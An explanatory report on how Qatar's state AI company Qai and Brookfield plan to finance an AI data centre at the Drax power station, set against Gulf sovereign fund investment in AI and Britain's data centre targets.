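# The Brookfield–Qai joint venture and Qatari state investment in UK AI data centres

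## The investors, and how an AI data centre is paid for

In early November 2026 Drax Group, which owns Britain's largest power station, announced plans for an artificial intelligence (AI) data centre on the station's land in North Yorkshire. Drax had signed an agreement with the asset manager Brookfield and Radiant, Brookfield's UK-headquartered AI infrastructure business. A joint venture between Brookfield and Qai, an AI company owned by the state of Qatar, is to provide the capital. Brookfield estimates the first phase at £2.5bn and says the whole development could exceed £20bn.

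The plan matters outside Yorkshire because of its size and who owns the money. Developers measure a data centre's size by the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). The UK aims to have 6 GW of data centres by 2030, according to Drax's *Enabling the UK's digital future*, and a finished site at Drax would have more than 1 GW, though much of it would come after that date. The partners also present the project as "sovereign AI", meaning a country's ability to run AI on capacity it controls, although some of the capital would belong to another country's government. None of the partners has yet made a final decision to build. Whether the money arrives depends on how investors usually finance data centres and what kind of investors these are.

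### Qatar's fund and Brookfield

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, often financed by oil and gas income. The government buys shares, property and companies while that income is high so that it can draw on them when the income falls. Invest in Spain (2026), the Spanish investment promotion agency, counted 109 active funds with more than $15 trillion in total. Five of the largest and most active are in the Gulf, including the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA). Roll (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy*, argues that the Gulf funds turn oil revenue into investment capital and also serve their governments' foreign policy. If so, expected profit may not be a fund's only reason for making a deal.

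Qatar founded QIA in 2005. *Qatar Investment Authority*, a profile by the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds, describes QIA's mandate as protecting and growing the country's wealth for future generations. QIA also invests in Qatari companies that fill gaps in the market and supplies cash when the local economy needs steadying. It may therefore have to bring money home in a bad year for gas exports, when the state also has the least new money to put into the fund.

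QIA does not publish comprehensive data on its holdings, so any total is an outside estimate. The latest is $580bn, from the research firm Global SWF, cited in Reuters' *Qatar sets up wealth fund division for domestic investments* (2026). Roughly a third of the assets are stakes in 45 Qatari state-owned enterprises, which QIA placed under a new division, Doha Investment, in September 2026. The rest are worth about $390bn. *Qatar Investment Authority consolidates domestic portfolio* (Sergie, 2026) reports that the new division includes Qatar Airways, Qatar National Bank and Qai, so the fund now holds the Qatari partner in a Yorkshire data centre in its domestic portfolio.

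Most of a fund's assets are already invested, so their total is a poor guide to what it can spend in a year. QIA invested $16.6bn in 2025, according to Global SWF figures reported by the business newsletter EnterpriseAM. Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI* puts QIA's spending on AI and digitalisation that year at $4bn. The venture with Brookfield has a headline size of $20bn, more than all of QIA's investments in 2025. That sum makes sense only if it is spread over several years and includes a good deal of money from sources other than Qatar.

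Brookfield Asset Management mainly invests money that belongs to other people. It had over $1 trillion under management in August 2026, according to Brookfield Asset Management's *Fundraised a Record $77 Billion in the Second Quarter* (2026), and its clients include pension plans, endowments, insurers, wealthy individuals and sovereign wealth funds. The company's own balance sheet showed total assets of about $20bn. (Brookfield Corporation, a separate company in Toronto, owns a majority of the asset manager, as Bloomberg's *Brookfield’s Wealth Business Drives Third-Quarter Gains* (2025) notes.)

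Clients commit money to a fund, and Brookfield calls the cash when it has something to buy. At the end of June 2026 it had $149bn of uncalled commitments. It expected $68bn of that to bring in about $680m a year in fees once invested, or 1% a year. Brookfield also takes a share of the profits when an investment does well. Clients bear most of any loss. Brookfield therefore has a reason to invest in large projects, and a reason to pick ones that will not put clients off the next fund. QIA has one owner and can hold an asset for decades if that owner wishes.

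### What the money buys

The research group Epoch AI has published the most usable public estimates of what an AI data centre costs. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical capital cost of $44bn per gigawatt of server power, made up of $30bn for computing hardware and $14bn for land, building, electrical and mechanical equipment and construction labour. *The finances of AI*, from May 2026, puts the cost at $38bn up front and $0.9bn a year to run. Both estimates are rough. Epoch AI describes its one-gigawatt cost model as stylised. It assumes that a US hyperscaler (one of the giant cloud companies) owns and operates the site and uses only one type of Nvidia server. Location, financing and the source of power would all change the figure.

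Land and a grid connection make up a small part of the total cost, but they can take the longest to get. *The energy nexus*, a briefing by the law firm BCLP, cites a survey in which 48% of UK data centre developers named access to power as their biggest scheduling constraint. Some have received connection dates of 2037 or later for viable projects. The landowner usually provides the site and connection, by selling or leasing the land or by taking a share in the project. Drax has over 1,000 acres and about 4 GW of grid access, but it is new to the data centre business. "This gets us into the data center space," its chief executive, Will Gardiner, said in *Drax plans a £20B AI data centre at Britain's largest power station* (Stan, 2026). Drax mainly contributes a site that could save a developer the years it might wait for a connection elsewhere.

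The building comes next, with the equipment that powers and cools it. Mechanical and electrical systems make up close to a third of total spending, according to figures from the broker Bernstein in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Generators and turbines account for about 6%, transformers 5%, and backup power units and cooling 4% each. A property developer or an infrastructure fund typically pays for the building and this equipment. The assets last a long time and earn a steady rent, which suits pension funds.

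Chips and the servers around them are the largest cost, and who pays for them varies most. A hyperscaler that rents a building normally installs its own servers, so the landlord pays only for the building. Alternatively, the operator buys the chips and servers and sells computing capacity, or compute, to customers who own no hardware. Based on Epoch AI's $44bn estimate, buying the hardware roughly triples what the operator has to finance, from $14bn to $44bn per gigawatt.

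Brookfield's £20bn for Drax includes chips, and the £2.5bn for the first phase very probably does too. That phase would have up to 100 MW. At Epoch AI's rates, 100 MW costs about $1.4bn without computing hardware and $3.8bn to $4.4bn with it. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, £2.5bn is $3.25bn, which is far more than the cost without hardware and a little less than the cost with it. These figures don't show who would buy the chips. A tenant could buy them, which would reduce the venture's share of the investment at the site but not the total.

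### The order in which a project meets its money

The first funding is equity, which investors provide in exchange for ownership, and they bear the first losses. The earliest equity pays for design, surveys and the planning application, before it is certain that the data centre will be built. If the project fails at this stage, the owners lose what they have spent, though that is usually a small part of the full cost.

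The owners then look for an anchor tenant, the main customer whose long lease makes it possible to finance the data centre. At Drax, Radiant is responsible for finding one and is seeking customer commitments before construction starts.

Once they have a lease, the owners can approach lenders, who accept a lower return because they are paid before the owners. Brookfield Asset Management borrowed in the second quarter of 2026 at about 4.8% for five years and 5.3% for ten. Lenders would normally charge more for a single unbuilt data centre with one customer than for a company with a trillion dollars under management. Shareholders funded much of the early spending on AI, but many of the largest AI companies have since turned to bonds and to private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and other non-bank lenders. City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets*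 reported that Bank officials regard this borrowing as the greater risk to UK financial stability, because a fall in AI valuations would then also cause losses for lenders.

Debt rarely covers the whole cost, and the equity still needed may be more than one fund wants to put into one building. The manager can then offer co-investment, in which some of its clients invest directly in the project alongside the fund, often at lower fees. This lets the manager do larger deals without raising a larger fund.

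The last step is the final investment decision, when each partner commits money to build. Until then, any of them can drop the project and lose only the development spending. Afterwards, the manager calls in cash from its clients, and the lenders pay out their loan in stages during construction. The Drax project has not reached this point and still lacks a tenant and planning consent.

### A worked example

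In this invented example, a data centre costs £1bn. Lenders provide 70%, or £700m, at 6% interest, and want the loan repaid in equal parts over 20 years. The owners put in £300m and want a return of 12% a year. The tenant pays for electricity and upkeep, so the rent only has to pay the lenders and the owners. In the first full year, the rent is £113m.

| First full year | Rent as planned | Rent down by a fifth |
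| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent | £113m | £90.4m |
| Interest on £700m at 6% | £42m | £42m |
| Loan repayment | £35m | £35m |
| Left for the owners | £36m | £13.4m |
| Return on the owners' £300m | 12% | 4.5% |

The 20% fall in rent cuts the owners' income by 63%, because the lenders must still be paid £77m. If the rent fell by about a third, the owners would be left with nothing. Had the owners paid the whole £1bn, they would have lost only a fifth of their income. But they would have needed more than three times the capital, and £120m of rent to make the same 12% return.

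The owners may not receive even the £13.4m. Loan contracts commonly stop payouts to owners when the ratio of income to debt payments falls below an agreed level. Here the ratio drops from 1.47 to 1.17. If the agreed level were 1.2, the cash would stay in the project's accounts that year.

An empty building would be much worse for the owners, who would owe £77m a year, about a quarter of their original stake, with no rent coming in. Few lenders would advance £700m on those terms, so the lease is signed before construction starts. The tenant's creditworthiness also matters, because a 15-year lease is worth little to a lender if the tenant could fail in year three.

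An operator that buys chips needs much higher payments from its customers, and needs them sooner, than a landlord with an identical building. Suppose £680m of the £1bn goes on computing hardware, about the share in Epoch AI's $44bn estimate, and that it earns income for only five years. The owners then have to recover £136m a year for the hardware alone, before any interest or profit, which is more than the entire rent in the table.

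The same example shows why the announced sizes of a fund, a venture and a project cannot be added together. Suppose the owners' £300m comes from a joint venture, into which an investment fund and a state company each put £150m. The fund's manager counts its £150m towards the size of the fund. The venture's partners announce £1bn, because they include the money they expect to borrow, and the developer announces a £1bn data centre. The three figures add up to £2.15bn, but there is only one £1bn data centre, and the owners have paid for £300m of it.

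Brookfield's announcements overlap in this way. Brookfield (2025) planned to invest in the $20bn venture through its Brookfield Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Fund (BAIIF), and described the venture as a cornerstone of a programme to mobilise up to $100bn worldwide. Any money BAIIF invested in Yorkshire through the venture would count towards the $100bn, the $20bn and the £20bn at Drax. Later announcements include a $100bn plan for a data centre campus in Kentucky, as large as the entire programme of December 2025. In August 2026, Brookfield said clients had committed $5bn to its AI infrastructure strategy.

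## Gulf state funds move into AI data centres, to late 2025

Qatar's neighbours were investing in AI data centres before Qai existed. Abu Dhabi set up an investment company for AI in 2024. Saudi Arabia launched a company to build and run data centres in 2025, and Kuwait joined an existing partnership. Qatar bought stakes through QIA.

The published figures for these deals overlap even more than Brookfield's do. IE University's *Sovereign Wealth Funds 2026* (2026) lists state funds' direct investments between July 2024 and December 2025. Funds seldom disclose their own share of a joint deal, so the study usually records the size of the whole deal. For example, four state funds joined a $10bn funding round for the software company Databricks in December 2024, and the full $10bn counts towards each fund's total.

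### Abu Dhabi

Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, and the local AI company G42 founded MGX in March 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and brother of its president, oversees MGX. The firm hoped to eventually exceed $100bn in assets, according to a profile on Magzter. IE University counts nine MGX deals by the end of 2025, with a median size of $4bn. No other leading fund's median reached $1bn. MGX joined two funding rounds for OpenAI, two for Databricks and one for xAI, and took part in a $2.18bn deal for Khazna Data Centers, an Emirati operator.

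MGX became widely known through Stargate, a venture to build data centres for OpenAI, announced at the White House in January 2025. The partners planned to invest $100bn at first and $500bn over four years. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI named MGX among the initial equity funders. According to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025), SoftBank would raise part of the first $100bn as debt from outside lenders. The usual figure for MGX's share is $7bn. The Information reported that MGX planned to contribute this sum, while UAE Preferred, a promotional site, calls it a commitment in *MGX Invests in American AI* (2025).

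Stargate had little to spend that money on in 2025. Months after the launch, it had yet to close a deal for a single data centre, and the partners had cut their plan for the year to one small site, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Bisnow's *OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank*. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* reports that the venture had no staff more than a year after the launch. OpenAI made separate deals with Oracle and others, and now describes Stargate as an "umbrella for our compute strategy", in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*.

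Outside investors financed the data centres built under the Stargate name. The first, a 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, Texas, belongs to a $15bn joint venture between the asset manager Blue Owl and the developer Crusoe. JPMorgan Chase arranged the construction loans, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025). Abu Dhabi has an indirect interest in the campus through Mubadala, which joined a $1.4bn funding round for Crusoe in October 2025.

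MGX's other large American project, the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), got further. MGX founded it in September 2024 with Microsoft, BlackRock and BlackRock's subsidiary Global Infrastructure Partners to invest in data centres and the power plants that supply them. AIP aims to raise $30bn of equity, which, with borrowing, could support $100bn of investment. Its first investors signed up at an initial closing in October 2025, according to Ropes & Gray (2026), the law firm that advised Singapore's state investor Temasek on joining.

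That month AIP and its partners agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an operator in North and Latin America, from funds managed by Macquarie. The National (2025) reported that the deal valued Aligned at about $40bn including debt, and that the buyers expected to complete it in the first half of 2026. They completed it on 21 July 2026, according to Aligned Data Centers (2026). The purchase pays the previous owners and does not itself add computing capacity. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that the buyers have committed a further $5bn to adding capacity.

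MGX's French project is the closest precedent for Drax because it also uses Gulf state money to back a very large site in Europe. In February 2025 the French and Emirati governments announced a 1 GW AI campus and put the investment at €30bn to €50bn. MGX's partners include the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the AI developer Mistral, which is to have priority access to the capacity. That gives the project a likely customer among its founders, which Drax still lacks. The partners now plan as much as 3 GW, according to Varghese. At the end of 2025, construction was not due to start until the second half of 2026.

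Abu Dhabi's own totals do not show how much it has spent. In September 2026 the emirate's financial centre reported more than $100bn of AI capital. Dina (2026), in *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?*, pointed out that the announcement described the money as both deployed and held, and that a single fund made up half of it.

### Saudi Arabia and Kuwait

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) launched Humain in May 2025. Humain is meant to own data centres in Saudi Arabia and sell computing capacity, whereas MGX mostly buys stakes in other companies. IE University lists a partnership of about $10bn with Google Cloud, a $10bn joint venture with the chip designer AMD, and agreements with Nvidia and Qualcomm. In October 2025 the state oil company Aramco signed terms to take a significant minority stake in Humain, with PIF keeping the majority.

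Humain aims to reach 1.9 GW by 2030, according to *Concentration and Convergence* (2026), the annual review of the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds. At Epoch AI's figure of $44bn per gigawatt, that would cost about $84bn, roughly four times the two $10bn partnerships combined. By the end of 2025 Humain had begun building in Riyadh and Dammam and expected its first data centres to open in early 2026.

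PIF committed $36.2bn in 2025, more than any other state investor, but about 80% of that was for the video game publisher Electronic Arts rather than AI. The remaining $7bn or so was less than the headline figure of either Humain partnership.

The Kuwait Investment Authority (KIA) manages about $1tn and has rarely invested directly in technology. It entered AI in June 2025 by joining AIP. BlackRock (2025) described KIA as AIP's first financial anchor investor from outside the founding group. KIA did not announce how much it would contribute. Its infrastructure arm, Wren House, also took part in the Aligned purchase, with Milbank (2026) as its adviser. KIA also backs Brookfield's AI fund.

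News reports give different figures for Kuwait's spending on AI and digitalisation, although they draw on the same Global SWF report. Gulf News reported $6bn in 2025 alone. Times Kuwait's *Kuwait invests $9bn in AI and digital sectors* gave $9bn over five years, of which $6bn was for digital investments and $3bn for AI. The five-year period is more plausible, because KIA's investments of all kinds totalled only $6.5bn in 2025, according to EnterpriseAM. If so, the $4bn that Gulf News reported for QIA's AI and digital spending in 2025 may also cover a longer period.

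Estimates of AI investment depend as much on the definition used as on the period covered. Gulf News put spending on AI and digitalisation by all state investors at $66bn in 2025, while Global SWF (2026), in its own summary, counted $21bn for AI over six years.

### What QIA bought before December 2025

According to Middle East AI News' *Brookfield, Qai form $20B AI infrastructure venture*, Qatar was slower to invest than the UAE and Saudi Arabia. But QIA made several large AI deals in the year before Qai's launch. The main deals on IE University's list are below.

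| Date | Investment | Headline sum | What the sum covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | xAI, an AI developer | $6bn | The whole funding round |
| December 2024 | Databricks, data and AI software | $10bn | The whole funding round |
| September 2025 | Anthropic, an AI developer | $13bn | The whole funding round |
| September 2025 | PsiQuantum, quantum computers | $1bn | The whole funding round |
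| September 2025 | Data centre platform with Blue Owl | More than $3bn | The platform's initial assets |
| November 2025 | d-Matrix, AI chips | $275m | The whole funding round |

The four 2025 deals are worth more than $17bn, above QIA's total of $16.6bn for the year, so other investors must have provided part of the money.

The Anthropic stake was QIA's first in the company, which makes the Claude models. The round raised $13bn and valued Anthropic at $183bn, according to the Qatar Investment Authority's *QIA participates in Anthropic's Series F $13 billion fundraise* (2025). bne IntelliNews' *Qatar backs AI firm Anthropic in $13bn Series F* (2025) noted that QIA did not disclose its own stake. Anthropic called QIA one of its "significant investors". Both QIA and Anthropic name the investment firm ICONIQ as the lead, with Fidelity and Lightspeed as co-leads, so IE University goes too far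 in describing the round as jointly underwritten by QIA and Singapore's GIC.

An agreement with Blue Owl brought QIA closer to owning data centres. The partners signed it "with the objective of creating" a platform, and expected QIA's contribution to help launch the platform with more than $3bn of data centre assets (Qatar Investment Authority, 2025). Semafor's *Qatar's sovereign wealth fund partners with Blue Owl on AI* (2025) went further, reporting that the two were "pouring $3 billion into AI infrastructure". The partners' statement doesn't give the size of QIA's contribution or specify how much of the $3bn would pay for new buildings. Blue Owl already had an interest in 104 facilities through this part of its business, so some of the initial assets may well have existed before the deal.

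QIA had invested in AI before it set up Qai, but mostly as one shareholder among many. In its partnership with the American manager Blue Owl, QIA provided long-term capital and Blue Owl the data centre business. QIA chose a similar arrangement with Brookfield ten weeks later.

### Returns and life after oil

The funds have made large paper gains on their stakes in AI developers. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5tn, according to Arab News' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That is about eight times the valuation at which QIA first invested. QIA's gain per share would be smaller, because Anthropic issued many new shares in between. MGX invested over several rounds and had an unrealised gain of about $20bn at the close on 19 November, Varghese reports. It also owns shares in OpenAI and xAI, so it did not rely on a single developer.

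A data centre's owner, by contrast, collects rent under a lease and cannot expect the building to become eight times as valuable in fourteen months. Anthropic's success supports the claim that Gulf funds buy AI companies for profit, but it is weak evidence that their data centres will be profitable. Most of those were still plans or building sites at the end of 2025. Aligned was an established business, but the Gulf investors there were buying from an earlier investor.

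Gulf governments also present AI as a way to make their economies less dependent on oil and gas. Humain fits this aim best, since it would sell a new service from inside Saudi Arabia. Of PIF's 20 deals in IE University's study, 11 were for Saudi projects or joint ventures. Shares in an American company give the state income that doesn't depend on the oil price, but create few jobs or businesses at home.

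By that standard, most of the money in 2025 went to the wrong place. The US received 47% of state investment worldwide, according to Global SWF, while investment in emerging markets, including Saudi Arabia, fell by 26%. Data centres in the Gulf would not end the dependence on fossil fuels either. Qatar generates most of its electricity from gas, so a data centre there would in effect turn gas into computing capacity for sale. Qatar would be less exposed to gas export prices but would still rely on the gas field.

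### Chips in exchange for capital

The US requires a licence for exports of the most advanced AI chips to the Gulf, partly because officials fear that the chips could reach China. A large data centre in Abu Dhabi or Doha therefore depends on US government approval. When President Donald Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in May 2025, the governments announced agreements that linked chip access to investment in the US.

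The UAE's terms were the most explicit. According to the White House, the UAE would invest in, build or finance data centres in the US at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also promised to do more to prevent the diversion of American technology. In exchange, it could expect far more chips. The agreement centred on a new 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. On 22 May, G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco announced that they would build a computing cluster there called Stargate UAE, according to SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025). They expected the first 200 MW in 2026.

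At Epoch AI's rate, filling the 5 GW campus would cost about $220bn, and matching it in the US would cost about as much again. Mubadala, the most active Gulf fund apart from PIF, invested $32.7bn in total in 2025. The UAE could meet the promise only over many years and with heavy borrowing, which the word "finance" seems to allow.

Saudi Arabia and Qatar made broader promises. Saudi Arabia pledged $600bn of investment in the US, and QIA's chief executive spoke of an additional $500bn over ten years. That would be $50bn a year, three times what QIA invested worldwide in 2025. To come close, QIA would have to sell assets elsewhere or count its partners' money.

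Chip deliveries lagged behind the pledges. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, each company's full allocation would be enough for a data centre of roughly 70 MW. The licences show that the exchange had begun to work, but on a far smaller scale than the 5 GW campus.

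Chip access explains some of the funds' investments better than others. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were planning large sites at home and needed the licences. Qatar had not announced a comparable site before December 2025, so chip access does not easily explain its stakes in Anthropic and the Blue Owl platform. The timing is also a problem, because MGX helped to found AIP eight months before the May agreements and joined Stargate four months before them. MGX may have been seeking goodwill in advance, but an investor interested only in profit could have made the same investments.

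### Political ties

The link to politics is clearest in Abu Dhabi, where the national security adviser oversees the investor, MGX. UAE Preferred's *MGX Joins $500 Billion US AI Infrastructure Partnership Stargate* presents Stargate as part of a UAE commitment to invest $1.4tn in the US over ten years. In December 2025 MGX also joined the $2.1bn venture that took over TikTok's American operations, which was created only because the US government wanted them separated from their Chinese owner. IE University argues that Washington would have accepted few Gulf state investors in that role. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, reported that a UAE delegation was seeking closer relations with American companies when Anthropic listed in New York in 2026.

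The concentration of money in the US does not by itself show that the funds had political aims, because most of the leading AI companies outside China are American and a fund without such aims would also have bought there. In The Standard's *US draws bulk of state owned investment in 2025*, Global SWF's managing director, Diego Lopez, attributed the surge to spending on digital infrastructure, data centres and AI companies. IFSWF found that the US share of disclosed direct investment rose from about 28% in 2021 to over 41% in 2025, as geopolitical tension increased, but warned that its data could not distinguish a retreat to trusted countries from a search for higher returns.

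The TikTok deal is better evidence, because politics created the opportunity. It concerns one fund, though, and Abu Dhabi's motives are not necessarily Qatar's.

### Who needed the money

AI developers with large losses had good reason to welcome the Gulf funds. OpenAI tried to build its own data centres, but lenders would not finance billion-dollar projects for a company with an unproven business model, according to The Decoder. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reported that Anthropic turned to Middle Eastern sovereign wealth in 2025 after previously ignoring it. IE University argues that venture capital and pension funds can no longer pay for the largest AI funding rounds alone. By its count, state funds had invested in 62% of private companies worth more than $50bn.

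The biggest technology companies planned about $750bn of capital spending for 2026, nearly all of it on data centres, chips and power, according to IFSWF. The world's sovereign wealth funds disclosed about $8.5bn of direct investment in the same areas in 2025, little more than 1% of that amount, and some of it came from funds outside the Gulf.

This comparison may understate the funds' importance. The $8.5bn excludes undisclosed deals, money invested through outside managers, and shares in AI developers, which spend much of what they raise on computing capacity. The funds put another $9.8bn into digital investments, which include those shares. Combined with borrowing in the proportions AIP plans, the $8.5bn could support about $28bn of construction, which would still be less than 4% of $750bn.

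Large companies also have other sources of outside money. Meta is developing its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, which will cost about $27bn, through a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl. The funds are raising part of their share by selling debt to the bond manager PIMCO and others, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Represents Blue Owl on Joint Venture with Meta* (2025). Meta will lease the campus and has guaranteed part of its future value, which makes the debt much safer. At Abilene, a long lease to one of America's 100 largest companies also made the project's debt safer.

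A strong tenant makes Gulf capital easier to replace. Other infrastructure funds might be willing to take Qatar's place if Radiant signs one at Drax, but few would otherwise.

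## Qatari money in Britain and Britain's search for data centre investors, 2022 to 2025

Qatar was a large investor in Britain long before Drax, but mainly in property, shops, hotels and aviation. QIA and Brookfield had been business partners in London since 2015. In the 2020s, the British government began looking for foreign investors to pay for data centres.

### What Qatar owned

In April 2025, the British and Qatari governments put Qatari investment in the UK at over £40bn, the same figure they had given in 2022 (*Second Qatar-UK Strategic Dialogue 2025 Joint Communiqué*, Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Some years earlier, after the Brexit referendum, Qatar's finance minister had already put the total at £35bn to £40bn and was planning another £5bn, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The £40bn figure looks like a round number that nobody has recalculated, so it can't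 show how much new money has arrived.

*The Economic Contribution of Qatari Investment in the UK* (2025), a study by the consultancy Cebr that Qatar's government paid for, covers companies in which Qatari investors own at least 10%.

| Sector | Main holdings | Companies' turnover, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retail | Sainsbury's, Harrods | £32.1bn |
| Air transport | British Airways' parent IAG, Heathrow | £14.1bn |
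| Wholesale | Not specified | £5.8bn |
| Property | Canary Wharf Group, the Shard, Chelsea Barracks | £0.8bn |
| Finance | Al Rayan Bank, Starling Bank | £0.4bn |
| Hotels | Claridge's, the Savoy, the Ritz | £0.4bn |
| Gas | South Hook import terminal | £0.1bn |

Turnover is a poor guide to what the stakes are worth. Cebr appears to count all of a company's sales, however small the Qatari share, so a supermarket chain ranks far above Canary Wharf. Property is probably a much larger part of the £40bn than of the turnover. The list also mixes state funds with private Qatari buyers, such as the owner of the Ritz.

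Some of the money was in infrastructure. Qatar held 20% of Heathrow, according to Qatar News Agency (2024), as well as its share of South Hook. QIA put £500m into the water company Severn Trent and £85m into Rolls-Royce SMR, which is developing small nuclear reactors. The governments have never broken down the £40bn, so infrastructure's share is not publicly known. Technology was clearly a small part. Cebr's list has no data centre operator, although it leaves out stakes below 10%. QIA's more recent purchases are also mostly outside technology. In July 2026, for example, it took part in the buyout of the asset manager Janus Henderson (Gulf Times, *QIA announces completion of Janus Henderson’s take-private transaction*, 2026).

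Canary Wharf is the Qatari investment most relevant to Drax, because QIA owns it with Brookfield. The two bid together for Songbird Estates, the majority owner of Canary Wharf Group, in late 2014, when QIA already had 28.6% of Songbird. Songbird's other big shareholders resisted for months and gave in shortly before the deadline in January 2015, according to MEED's *QIA-led consortium acquires parent company of Canary Wharf group*. The partners have now shared a large British asset for more than a decade. They also have experience of depending on one big tenant. HSBC's lease on the tower at 8 Canada Square ends in 2027, and QIA and Canary Wharf Group plan to rebuild it as a mix of offices, leisure and education, but a data centre that lost its tenant would be harder to convert.

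### The £10bn partnership

In May 2022 QIA and the UK's Office for Investment signed a Strategic Investment Partnership. According to the UK government's *Joint Communiqué* (2022), Qatar was "looking for opportunities to invest around £10bn" over five years. Downing Street went further, announcing that the partnership "will see Qatar invest up to £10 billion" in sectors including financial technology, zero-emission vehicles, life sciences and cyber security. A year later, according to Trends MENA's *Qatar Investment Authority to invest $12.4bn in UK economy*, QIA's chief executive repeated the sum and gave the period as 2022 to 2027. By 2025 Cebr was calling it a commitment, although the communiqué describes an intention and "up to" sets no minimum.

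During the emir's state visit in December 2024, Qatar pledged a further £1bn for climate technology, with part of the money going to Rolls-Royce programmes (Fortune, 2024). The plan was partly an old one, since the 2022 communiqué had already welcomed progress on a partnership between Rolls-Royce and the Qatar Foundation to build two campuses for climate technology companies. Neither government made clear whether the £1bn was additional to the £10bn.

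Little information is available on how much of its pledged money Qatar has invested. In October 2025 the Treasury minister Lucy Rigby told Parliament that all of Britain's partnerships with sovereign wealth funds had together produced over £30bn of commitments and about £20bn of investment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2025). Rigby gave no figure for Qatar. If Qatar had matched the average, it would have invested between £6bn and £7bn by then, but the share invested could have varied widely between partnerships.

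Other evidence gives little reason to assume that Qatari investment was on pace to reach £10bn. When an MP asked in 2025 what the Qatari partnership had done for clean energy, the minister cited the £1bn pledge but no money spent, in a reply also on Parallel Parliament. By contrast, the United Arab Emirates published a figure for its own partnership with Britain, which an early count by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs put at over £1.1bn since March 2021. The largest new Qatari investment that Cebr describes, in Severn Trent, equals 5% of the £10bn. QIA bought into Rolls-Royce SMR in 2021, before the partnership began. It sold some of its Sainsbury's shares in October 2024, so its total holdings grew by less than it spent.

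### How much of it went to AI

There is no public record of Qatari state money going into a British data centre before Drax. QIA did back at least one British AI company. In 2023 it led a funding round of more than $250m for Builder.ai, a London start-up that sold AI-assisted app development and became insolvent two years later.

The two governments also discussed AI, as a subject for research. The AI item at the 2024 state visit was a joint study led by Queen Mary University of London with Hamad bin Khalifa University in Doha, according to the UK government's *UK and Qatar launch project to boost artificial intelligence collaboration*. Britain paid for the study through its Gulf Strategy Fund, according to Queen Mary's *UK-Qatar Joint AI Research Commission Final Report*. In April 2025 ministers from both countries agreed to cooperate on AI in "potential areas such as compute", without specifying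 a sum.

France's 2024 agreement with Qatar, for €10bn of investment by 2030, listed AI and semiconductors among its sectors, according to Middle East AI News' *Qatar to invest £1 billion in UK climate tech partnership*. Britain's 2022 agreement did not mention AI, possibly because it came six months before ChatGPT launched.

### The 6 GW aim

The technology investor Matt Clifford wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025. The plan called for far more publicly owned compute for researchers and the creation of AI Growth Zones, where the state would help private developers get power and planning permission. The government set the target of 6 GW by 2030 later that year.

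The latest version of the target is in HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant*, published in October 2026. The Treasury estimates that the national interest "will require 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030". This is stricter than Drax's wording, which refers to data centres in general. Britain already has about 2 GW of data centre capacity, much of it built for ordinary computing. The Treasury argues that Britain should not rely almost entirely on data centres overseas. This argument concerns where data centres are located and does not rule out foreign ownership.

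At Epoch AI's figure of $44bn per gigawatt, 6 GW of data centres would cost about $264bn, or £200bn at $1.30 to the pound. Private firms had pledged £100bn to the UK's whole AI sector by March 2026, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even if they kept every pledge and spent all the money on data centres, Britain would have only half of what it needs.

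The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which plans Britain's grid, does not seem to expect the government to meet its target on time. It forecasts that data centres will use 14.6 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2031 and 23.5 in 2036, when it expects 8.7 GW of connected capacity. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) collects these figures. If the ratio of electricity use to capacity is the same in both years, the 2031 forecast implies about 5.4 GW of data centres of all kinds, but the government wants more than that for AI alone by 2030.

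### What a growth zone offers

The government chose Culham in Oxfordshire, home of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as the first AI Growth Zone. It later added zones in the North East of England, Wales and Lanarkshire, and Drax has also sought the status. The most concrete benefit is cheaper electricity. From April 2027, if Parliament passes the necessary legislation, data centres in the zones are to get up to £24 off each megawatt-hour in Scotland and up to £14 in the North East.

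The discount is small compared with the UK's very high electricity prices. Very large business users in the UK paid 21.76p per kilowatt-hour in late 2025, the most among 14 countries that reported prices, according to Anthony at GridteamAI. The median was 10.47p, and French users paid 6.23p. At these prices, a 100 MW data centre running at full power all year would pay about £191m in Britain and £55m in France. The discount would save it £12m in the North East or £21m in Scotland.

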